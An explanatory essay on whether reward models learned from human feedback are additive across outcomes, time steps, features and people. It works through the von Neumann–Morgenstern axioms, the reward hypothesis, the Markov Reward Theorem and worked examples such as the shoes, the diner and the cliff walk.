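# Whether utility functions learned from human feedback are additive across outcomes

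## What it means for a learned utility function to be additive

A utility function represents someone's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes they prefer. An outcome can be anything the person evaluates, from one answer on a screen to a whole course of events. The function is additive when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Many preferences don't have this form, and economists were already proving theorems about which ones do in the 1950s.

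The question became practical when AI developers began training chatbots and other systems on a numerical score that a neural network has learned from human judgements. They treat this score much as an economist treats utility, averaging it over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Depending on the system, they may also sum it over the steps of a task, over separate qualities of one answer, or over the people who supplied the judgements. Whether the result reflects anyone's preferences depends on which of these sums they take and on what the original scores measured.

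### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher numerical reward. The reward is easy to write down for a video game, but nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people instead. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip was better, and fitted a network to the answers. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

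*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking, each with a winner and a loser. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high scores. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) through the same sequence.

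Why rankings and not marks out of ten? People are inconsistent when they give absolute marks, which is the reason *Deep Learning for Physicists* offers, and Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to make in some domains. But a comparison yields only a winner and a loser, and the developer wants numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a person picks A over B is

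P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of one point gives it about 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a more intuitive version. Each item has a hidden positive strength and wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths, so an item with a strength of three beats an item with a strength of one three times in four. The scores are the logarithms of the strengths. In chess, a gap in Elo ratings corresponds to a chance of winning in much the same way.

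Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice. If the network scored the winner two points above the loser, the penalty is 0.13; if it scored the winner two points below, the penalty is 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), it has become the default for reward models that learn from pairs. The procedure simplifies how people choose. Christiano and colleagues amended it from the start by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters occasionally make mistakes even when one option is clearly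 better. Raters also often disagree, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Then comes the maximising. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the language model receives a random prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

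over prompts x and responses y. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this last step, and β sets the price of drifting away from the earlier model. Without some such price, training tends to push the score up past the point where it still tracks what people like. Leave the penalty aside and the target is an expected score. Nothing here adds up rewards over the words of the response: the score belongs to the response as a whole.

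### Order and distance

Averaging numbers makes sense only if they represent more than an order. Ordinal numbers show only which things rank higher. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Cardinal numbers also show how large the differences are.

An umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows the problem with ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella and staying dry has utility 5, and walking dry without it has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the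 three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Anyone who wants to maximise expected utility therefore has to explain where the distances between the utilities came from.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account in the 1940s. They looked at preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. They assumed four axioms:

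- Completeness: given any two lotteries, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between B and a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C.
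- Independence: A is at least as good as B if and only if a lottery with chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one with the same chance p of B, and otherwise C. This holds for every C and every p above 0 and below 1.

All four axioms can be disputed. Completeness rules out having no view on how two options compare, which is different from being indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A famous defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each swap and end up holding A again with less money. Continuity seems wrong when the worst outcome is death, since few people would say they'd risk their lives for $10, but people do accept the small risk of crossing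 the street to pick up a $10 bill.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the independence axiom with a choice between fruits. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. Another coin, with the same chance of heads, gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Under the axiom, you should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because tails gives you chocolate either way. Many people break this axiom in well-known choice problems, and some theorists think they are right to do so.

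Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, leaving all choices unchanged.

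The proof also gives a way to measure utility. The encyclopedia's holidaymaker likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, varying the odds until the holidaymaker is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, given by u′ = 4u + 1, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Once every outcome has been measured this way, each is as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Any lottery can then be reduced to a single lottery between those two, and on the scale from 0 to 1 its expected utility is the chance of the best outcome.

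So the 3/4 describes how someone gambles, not necessarily how much pleasure Bangkok would bring. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this when they wrote that they had in effect defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", a line quoted in the LessWrong essay *Pinpointing Utility*.

Developers of reward models rely on the theorem, usually without mentioning it. Lambert writes that in theory it justifies representing preferences with one function, but also lists reasons for doubt, including that preferences change over time and can depend on how the options are displayed on screen. InstructGPT's contractors also compared finished responses, not lotteries. The differences between their reward model's scores reflect how reliably one response is preferred to another, and it takes a separate argument to show that choices between lotteries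 would imply the same differences.

### Four kinds of adding

The theorem covers averaging the utilities of a lottery's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Only one of these outcomes will happen, so none can affect how good another is. This is the main reason the independence axiom is plausible. The reasoning doesn't extend to parts that occur together in one outcome. People who talk about "summing utilities" often mean one of three other operations, and the four axioms don't justify any of them.

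One meaning of "additive" is that utility adds up over steps in time. In reinforcement learning, a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, each step earns a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues used such a sum in their model of the human judge, where the r in the Bradley–Terry formula is the total reward over all the moments of a clip. They note that leaving out a discount for later moments amounts to treating the judge as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. The axioms don't require such a sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the theorem gives each whole trajectory a utility but doesn't relate it to the utilities of the trajectory's pieces, so getting the sum takes a further axiom. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, accepts all four axioms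 and shows that the utilities of the separate stages of a repeated bet can't simply be added. Most people value a second $1,000 less than the first, so winning it twice is worth less to them than twice the value of winning once.

Adding over features concerns the parts of a single outcome, such as the accuracy and the brevity of an answer. *Pinpointing Utility* has a homely case, a day that may or may not bring sunshine and may or may not bring a tasty sandwich. Compare two lotteries. In one, a fair coin decides between a day with both and a day with neither. In the other, the coin decides between sunshine alone and a sandwich alone. Each lottery gives a 50% chance of sun and a 50% chance of a sandwich, and they differ only in whether the two arrive together. Someone who is indifferent between them has

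½u(both) + ½u(neither) = ½u(sun) + ½u(sandwich)

Double this and subtract 2u(neither) from each side:

u(both) − u(neither) = [u(sun) − u(neither)] + [u(sandwich) − u(neither)]

A learned utility function is additive over two outcomes if the gain from getting both equals the sum of the gains from getting each alone. For example, it is not additive over bread and sunshine if the value the person places on bread depends on whether it is sunny. The gains have to be measured from a baseline, because adding a constant to every utility changes no choice but would break the equality if it used raw utilities.

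The remaining operation is adding over people. Each person's utility function has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Two people may both rank Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam, and both place Bangkok exactly 3/4 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. They would then make the same choices between gambles on these cities, even if one would love Cardiff and the other only dislikes it least. Multiplying the first person's utilities by a hundred leaves that person's choices unchanged, but can change which plan has the highest total for the pair. RLHF usually avoids choosing a unit for each person by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting a single score, but the pooling still implicitly determines how much each person's preferences count.

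### Common units

A utility function can be additive and still misrepresent preferences if its terms use units of unequal worth. Suppose a reader's preferences over answers are additive over accuracy and brevity, and the full range of brevity is worth as much to the reader as a tenth of the range of accuracy. If someone measures each quality separately with lotteries, with 0 for the worst level and 1 for the best, adding the two numbers wrongly treats the two full ranges as equally valuable. The correct sum is 10 × accuracy + 1 × brevity. Alternatively, one can measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10, so that a point of accuracy and a point of brevity are worth the same, and add the two numbers directly.

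A sum of that last sort is unit-scaled, meaning that all its parts share one unit and each has weight one. Features can be put in a common unit by learning the exchange rate between them and converting. For steps in time, requiring a unit-scaled sum can restrict the preferences. If the same reward function applies at every step and a discount multiplies the weight by 0.9 each time, the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The return is additive but not unit-scaled, and no single change of unit will make all the weights equal one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work with a more general form in which every step contributes a reward and also multiplies the value of everything after it. The unit-scaled sum is the special case where all those multipliers equal one.

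### A pair of shoes

A shopper values a pair of shoes at 10 and either shoe alone at 0, the same as no shoes. The shopper's utility function is not additive over shoes, because the two shoes' separate values sum to 0, not 10.

The shopper still maximises expected utility perfectly. The expected utility of any lottery over shoes is 10 times the chance of ending up with the pair, and the shopper takes whichever lottery has the higher chance. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity and independence. In the coin test, a coin that gives the pair on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 5, while a coin that gives the left shoe on heads and the right shoe on tails has an expected utility of 0. Both coins give a 50% chance of each shoe, so anyone with additive preferences would be indifferent between them, but this shopper would give up a lot to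 swap the second for the first.

If a developer still wants an additive score, they could use a baseline plus a fixed amount for each shoe and fit it by least squares to the four cases (nothing, left, right, pair). The best fit has a baseline of −2.5 and adds 5 for each shoe, so it rates having no shoes at −2.5, a lone shoe at 2.5 and the pair at 7.5. All four ratings are wrong. The difference between no shoes and the pair is correct, at 10, but the score adds 5 for each shoe, while for the shopper the first adds 0 and the second adds 10. A system that maximised this score would give up something worth 4 to the shopper to get one useless left shoe.

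Whether preferences are additive also depends on how the outcome is divided into parts. Suppose the shopper buys the shoes in two steps, first the left and then the right. If the description of the shopper's situation includes the shoe already bought, the first purchase can get a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 10, which sum to the pair's value of 10. The same preferences are then additive over steps, even though they are not additive over shoes.

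Three positions on additivity recur in the literature. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues examine, is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Pinpointing Utility* and others hold that utility belongs to whole outcomes. On this view, averaging utilities by probability is sound, but adding up utilities for parts of an outcome is right only where the preferences have that structure. A third group also rejects the averaging, usually along with the independence axiom, and holds that a reasonable person may care about how a lottery's outcomes are spread as well as their expected utility.

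## The view that consistent goals can be written as a sum of rewards

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. A chess program might get 1 for the move that wins the game and 0 for every other move. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every second it spends inside, so the fastest way out has the highest total. Sutton says goals can be "well thought of" this way, so an animal can fit the hypothesis without keeping a running total.

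Bowling and colleagues explain why this view matters using the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal is a sum of rewards, then a machine that could maximise any such sum would be intelligent by this definition, and solving reinforcement learning would solve AI. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues went further, proposing that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to learn to see, to remember where it buried its nuts and to deal with other squirrels.

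Two versions of the reward hypothesis are true but uninformative. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if a goal is just one desired way of behaving, it can be represented by a reward of +1 for every action that fits it and −1 for every other action. But most goals also rank the ways of falling short, and this reward ranks them only by the number of wrong actions. In the second version, the reward may depend on the entire past. It can then represent any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, because the reward at each step can equal the change in utility at that step. The interesting version is that Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, can represent goals that rank every possible course of events.

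### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh worked out what this requires by adding one axiom at a time to the usual four. In their set-up, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each such move is a transition. Write τ·L for a trajectory τ followed by a lottery L over what happens next. The first new axiom, memorylessness, is that for any τ ending in the state where the lotteries L and M begin,

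τ·L is at least as good as τ·M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

They support it by analogy with prediction. In the worlds they consider, the present state contains everything that helps to predict the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures.

A diner chooses a starter and then a main course. The four axioms allow the diner to prefer fish to pie after soup, but pie to fish after garlic bread. Memorylessness rules this out if the state between courses is the same in both cases, so a diner who prefers fish after one starter must also prefer it after the other.

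The form of the utility function then follows quickly. Let t be the transition of eating the soup. There are two ways to score a lottery L over main courses: by its own utility, u(L), or by the utility of the soup followed by it, u(t·L). Both scores average over probabilities, and by memorylessness both rank the lotteries identically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two such scores can differ only by a positive affine transformation. So there must be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) such that, for every trajectory τ that can follow t,

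u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

If we give the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, then r(t) is the utility of step t by itself, and the multiplier m(t) scales the utility of everything after that step. Over three steps, the total utility is r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃. Changing the unit of utility rescales every reward but not the multipliers.

The new axiom makes the utility function much simpler. Suppose an agent makes ten choices in a row, with two options each time. Without the axiom, each of the 1,024 complete trajectories could need its own utility, but with it, two numbers for each of the 20 transitions are enough. The agent can also ignore how it reached its present state, because the past multiplies the value of every possible future by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which doesn't change which future is best.

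Memoryless preferences can be stranger than they sound. Suppose fish is worth 10 and pie is worth 8. Soup has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1, while garlic bread has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, because it is delicious but very filling.

| Starter | Followed by fish | Followed by pie |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 + 1 × 10 = 11 | 1 + 1 × 8 = 9 |
| Garlic bread | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 |

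The diner prefers fish to pie after either starter, so the diner's preferences are memoryless. The diner also prefers garlic bread to soup when each is eaten alone. But the diner values garlic bread followed by fish less than soup followed by pie, even though the first meal combines the better starter with the better main course. Adding a number for the starter to a number for the main course cannot produce this ranking.

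### Why a plain sum needs a stronger axiom

To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom that they call additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two trajectories that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries that start from it, and let N and K be any other lotteries. Then for any probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

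if and only if

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N is at least as good as p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

They admit that additivity is hard to interpret. One way to read it is that memorylessness preserves the order of preferences, and additivity also preserves the size of the differences between them. Suppose K is better than N, and L is better than M by exactly enough to make up for it. Under additivity, L must still make up for it exactly after any other past that leads to the same state. So the past can't change which future is better or by how much. Memorylessness is the special case in which N and K are the same and one of the two pasts is empty.

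The proof that additivity forces every multiplier to equal one is short. Write ε for the empty trajectory and ~ for indifference. A coin that gives τ on heads and nothing on tails is as good as a coin that gives nothing on heads and τ on tails:

½τ + ½ε ~ ½ε + ½τ

Now put the transition t in front of whatever comes up on heads. Additivity says that the indifference survives, because both coins get the same new past with the same probability:

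½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ

Replace each lottery with its expected utility, remembering that u(ε) = 0:

½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] = ½r(t) + ½u(τ)

Cancelling r(t) leaves m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) isn't 0. If everything that can follow t is worth 0, the multiplier has no effect and we can set it to 1.

The second line of the proof applies the sun-and-sandwich test to steps in time. The first coin gives either both t and τ or neither, and the second gives one or the other. Say t has a reward of 2 and τ is worth 10. If the multiplier on τ is 0.9, the first coin is worth ½ × (2 + 0.9 × 10) = 5.5 and the second is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6. This person would rather have one of the two for sure than gamble on getting both, which breaks additivity. If the multiplier is 1, the first coin is worth ½ × 12 = 6, the same as the second, as the axiom requires.

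When every multiplier equals one, the utility of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The diner's puzzle also no longer arises, because a trajectory with a better first half and a better second half is always better overall.

An ordinary discount of 0.9 per step therefore breaks additivity if it describes what someone wants. But the discount can also represent the chance that the episode ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that an undiscounted sum gives the same expected total if the episode has a 10% chance of ending after each step. On that reading, the person values a reward tomorrow as much as one today, but the episode might end before they receive it. Both readings lead to the same behaviour in training, but they imply different preferences.

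Their third axiom, path-obliviousness, is stronger still. It applies when only the final result matters, as in chess or tennis, and not in gymnastics or diving, where the judges score the whole performance. The axiom allows us to replace one route with any other, even one from a different starting point, as long as the chances of each final state stay the same. If every state is reachable from some common starting point, the utility of a trajectory from state s to state s′ is then

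u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ is a function that gives every state a level, much like a height on a map. Suppose an agent passes through states at levels 0, 3, 1 and 7. Its rewards are 3, −2 and 6, which sum to 7, the difference between the last level and the first. The levels in the middle cancel, and any round trip is worth nothing. These preferences are about as friendly to a sum of rewards as preferences can be, but they leave no room for caring about how an agent gets its result, unless the description of the final state includes it.

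### A cliff walk that no fixed discount fits

Reinforcement learning usually applies one discount factor to all steps, mostly for practical reasons. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this choice is also rational and used the example of a walk along a cliff to answer.

The walker goes in one direction for ever, on a low, a middle or a high path. It is possible to jump down one level at a time but impossible to climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

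| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| Start on the middle path, jump to the low one at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start on the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

The walker's values don't look irrational, but no combination of one reward for each kind of step and a single discount γ below 1 can reproduce them. Walking one step on the middle path before jumping is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for a middle step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a high step must be 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so staying on the middle path for ever must be worth more than staying on the high path. With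 γ = 0.9, for example, staying on the middle path is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, but the walker values them at 0 and 50.

The numbers in the table fit a sum of rewards if the discount can differ between steps. For example, a high step could have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and a middle step a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. Taking the high path forever is then worth 25 / (1 − 0.5) = 50, and taking the middle path forever is worth 0. One high step followed by a route worth 70 is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and one middle step followed by a route worth 80 is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70.

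Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The most important of the other three is dynamic consistency, which requires that a person who knows their next action, and prefers one plan to another before taking it, still prefers that plan just afterwards. Under the remaining two, differences between plans don't matter if they could never affect what happens, and the very distant future eventually stops mattering. The result, with a reward and a multiplier for each combination of state and action, is almost the same as the one Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh later reached with a single extra axiom.

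Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from comparisons between trajectories, whereas Pitis starts from comparisons between pairs of a starting state and a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Pitis does this because a trajectory doesn't show the risks that didn't materialise. Someone who compares two clips of driving might judge what occurred or what could have occurred, and might rank the clips differently in each case. Pitis's choice avoids this ambiguity, but Pitis concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences between such abstract objects.

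Pitis's multipliers can exceed one, as long as the far future counts for less and less in the long run. Suppose staying on the high path has a multiplier of 1.2, but half the time the walker trips and slides to the middle, where the best continuation is worth 80. The value X of trying to stay up satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (½X + ½ × 80), so X = 182.5. A walker who never tripped would collect an infinite total, but the chance of never tripping is zero. Earlier economists had ruled out multipliers above one by requiring every imaginable sequence to have bounded utility, including sequences that could never happen. Pitis thinks this is too strict, and compares it to asking a chess player to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

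### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what the reward hypothesis requires, without declaring it true or false. They defined each phrase in Sutton's sentence. "Goals and purposes" became preferences between lotteries over finite trajectories of observations and actions. They defined these preferences without reference to any particular environment, though the environment limits which trajectories are possible. The "cumulative sum" became a discounted sum in which each transition can have its own discount, from 0 to 1.

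Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is based on the observation that preferences alone can express distances in utility. Suppose A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging and halving both sides gives ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C), which is indifference between two fair coin flips, one giving A or D and the other B or C. By changing the odds, we can also express that one gap is 0.9 times as large as another.

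The axiom uses this trick to say that putting a transition t in front of two futures, A and B, shrinks the gap between them by the factor γ(t):

[1 / (1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t) / (1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1 / (1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t) / (1 + γ(t))] A

The person who failed the additivity test still satisfies temporal γ-indifference, even though their utilities aren't a plain sum. If t has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, A is worth 10, and B is the empty trajectory, worth 0, then t·A is worth 11 and t·B is worth 2. The left side of the condition is (11 + 0.9 × 0) / 1.9 and the right side is (2 + 0.9 × 10) / 1.9, and both are about 5.79.

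The Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy the four usual axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every trajectory h, and the expected value of u ranks all lotteries correctly. One direction of the proof takes a couple of lines. Set A = h and B = ε in the axiom, take utilities, and multiply by 1 + γ(t). This gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) is by definition r(t), that is the formula. In the December 2026 revision of their paper, Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preferences represented in this way satisfy all five axioms.

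The discount is determined by the person's preferences rather than chosen by the engineer. If γ(t) is always 1, the result is an undiscounted total. If it is always 0.9, the result is ordinary discounting. If it is 0 at certain transitions, nothing after them counts, as at the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the reward and discount for each transition from preferences. It uses lotteries to measure the utility of the transition happening once and of it happening twice in a row, then sets γ(t) = u(t·t) / u(t) − 1. In the running example, one t is worth 2 and two in a row are worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so γ(t) = 3.8 / 2 − 1 = 0.9.

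When γ(t) = 1 for every transition, the axiom becomes

½(t·A) + ½B ~ ½(t·B) + ½A

Suppose a coin decides whether you get A, a concert, or B, a dental appointment, and t is an hour in a waiting room that comes before only one of them. You know in advance which one. With γ = 1 you don't care which it is, because the chance of having to wait is the same either way. With γ below 1 you would rather have the wait before the dentist. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four usual axioms, the γ = 1 case is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity, so the two papers' conditions for a plain sum of rewards pick out the same preferences.

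*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" by this theorem. That is fair if "sum" includes sums with a different discount at every step. But Sutton's sentence doesn't include a discount, and a sum without one needs the stronger condition. The theorem also excludes a small class of preferences that Pitis would allow. For example, an aperitif that makes the rest of the meal 20% better has a multiplier of 1.2, which is above Bowling and colleagues' upper limit of one.

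The theorem covers only finite trajectories, but a policy may run forever, so a further choice is needed about how to turn preferences between trajectories into preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the trajectories it produces are always at least as good. Abel, who co-authored the theorem, and Ho call this natural but "just one choice" in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026).

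### When the goal belongs to a designer

So far the agent and the owner of the goal have been the same, but in practice a designer has the goal and a separate system has to learn it. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by giving the designer their own stream of observations, which may include the agent's actions and things the agent doesn't see. If the designer's preferences over lotteries on these observations satisfy the five axioms, the designer can send the agent a reward that represents those preferences. Bowling and colleagues intend this to cover designers who express their goals by demonstrating good behaviour, ranking trajectories or answering an agent's questions.

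One proposal is for the designer to discount each reward before sending it. Suppose three events have rewards of 2, 5 and 4 to the designer, with a discount of 0.9 on everything after the first and a further 0.5 on everything after the second. The designer sends 2, then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, then 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8, and the agent adds them up to get 8.3. The agent gives every number a weight of one, even though the designer's preferences aren't additive in the strict sense. But the number sent for an event now depends on what came before it, so someone who looked only at the latest event and its number would misjudge how much the designer values that event.

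In learning from feedback, the axioms must hold for the person giving the feedback, over whatever that person observes. Whether the trained system behaves consistently is a separate question. The theorem can still apply to a rater who cares about how a conversation has gone so far, provided the rater's description of the present moment includes the relevant parts of the conversation.

### The case for the view

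One objection is that human choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in many ways, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. Pitis also cites a review of the evidence on how people value the future, which concluded that the discounted sum "has little empirical support". Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. Someone who misses a flight because they left home too late still wanted to catch it. Pitis similarly attributes human inconsistency to limited time and brainpower.

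I think this answer successfully defends the hypothesis, which is about what goals would look like if people expressed them rationally, so a list of human mistakes doesn't refute it. But the answer also narrows the claim, because defenders of the hypothesis then have to argue that a rational goal would satisfy all five axioms.

Bowling and colleagues argue for independence by appealing to consistency over time. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but then take the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. They propose a principle called sequential consistency: the best way to continue from some point shouldn't change merely because reaching that point has gone from possible to certain. They find this principle much harder to reject than independence. Independence implies sequential consistency, but not the reverse, so a person can accept sequential consistency and still doubt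 independence.

The arguments for the remaining axiom are mostly about what it makes possible. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if additivity holds and some parts of a trajectory are already fixed, an agent can optimise each of the other parts separately and ignore the fixed ones. Markov rewards also suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that work out the value of each state once and reuse it instead of evaluating every trajectory separately. Abel and Ho observe that this convenience explains much of the history of Markov rewards, more than any result about which goals rewards can express. Pitis adds that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, past behaviour would reveal little about future behaviour and learning would be impossible. These are good reasons to hope that a goal has this structure, and to describe states in enough detail that it does, but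 they aren't evidence that any particular person's goal has it.

The theorems make disagreement more precise. Under their definitions, a goal satisfies the axioms if and only if a Markov reward can represent it, so anyone with a goal that no Markov reward can represent must be breaking an axiom or rejecting a definition. Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that some risk-averse and multi-objective tasks have no such reward, and Bowling and colleagues identify which axioms similar cases violate.

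### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Distinguishing goals from behaviour helps a developer less when there is only behaviour to learn from. In inverse reinforcement learning, the developer tries to infer an agent's rewards from what it does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that the results may be inadequate unless the agent's preferences are known to satisfy the four usual axioms and additivity. Pitis suggests inferring the discounts along with the rewards. Researchers still often assume the simplest case. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the observed agent has a true reward function, and sets the discount to one for simplicity.

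Pitis proves that for any preferences satisfying the seven axioms, and any fixed discount below one, there is a reward function that ranks the best policy first and gives it the correct value. An observer can therefore always explain a perfect agent's behaviour with a fixed discount, so a good fit doesn't show that the discount is really fixed. If it isn't, the errors are in how the inferred reward ranks everything the agent didn't do.

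The cliff example shows how this could go wrong. A walker who starts on the high path immediately jumps down twice, because the low path is so good. With a discount of 0.9, rewards of −3 for a high step, −2 for a middle step and −2 for the jump between them fit this behaviour perfectly. If a rockfall then closes the low path, a system trained on these inferred rewards values staying on the high path at −30, and jumping to the middle path and staying there at −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. It therefore jumps, even though the walker's own utilities are 50 for staying and −2 for jumping.

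## The view that utility belongs to whole outcomes and need not be a sum

Someone who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms has a utility for every whole outcome, but the axioms don't require that utility to be a sum of the utilities of the outcome's parts. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, sums up the usual attitude with the slogan that there is no arguing about taste. If a person's preferences contain complicated interactions, an accurate utility function contains them too. On this view, a shopper who wants a pair of shoes but has no use for a single shoe isn't making a mistake. An additive utility function is a special case, so a developer who wants to use one has to check that it fits the person's preferences.

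### Features of a single outcome

The simplest test of additivity doesn't involve gambles. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, describes a tenant choosing between two flats. The tenant prefers a 50 m² central flat to a 40 m² flat at the beach when both cost £500 a month, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. If the tenant's utility were a sum of separate values for size, location and rent, the same change in rent would change both totals equally and leave the ranking the same, so these preferences aren't additive over those attributes.

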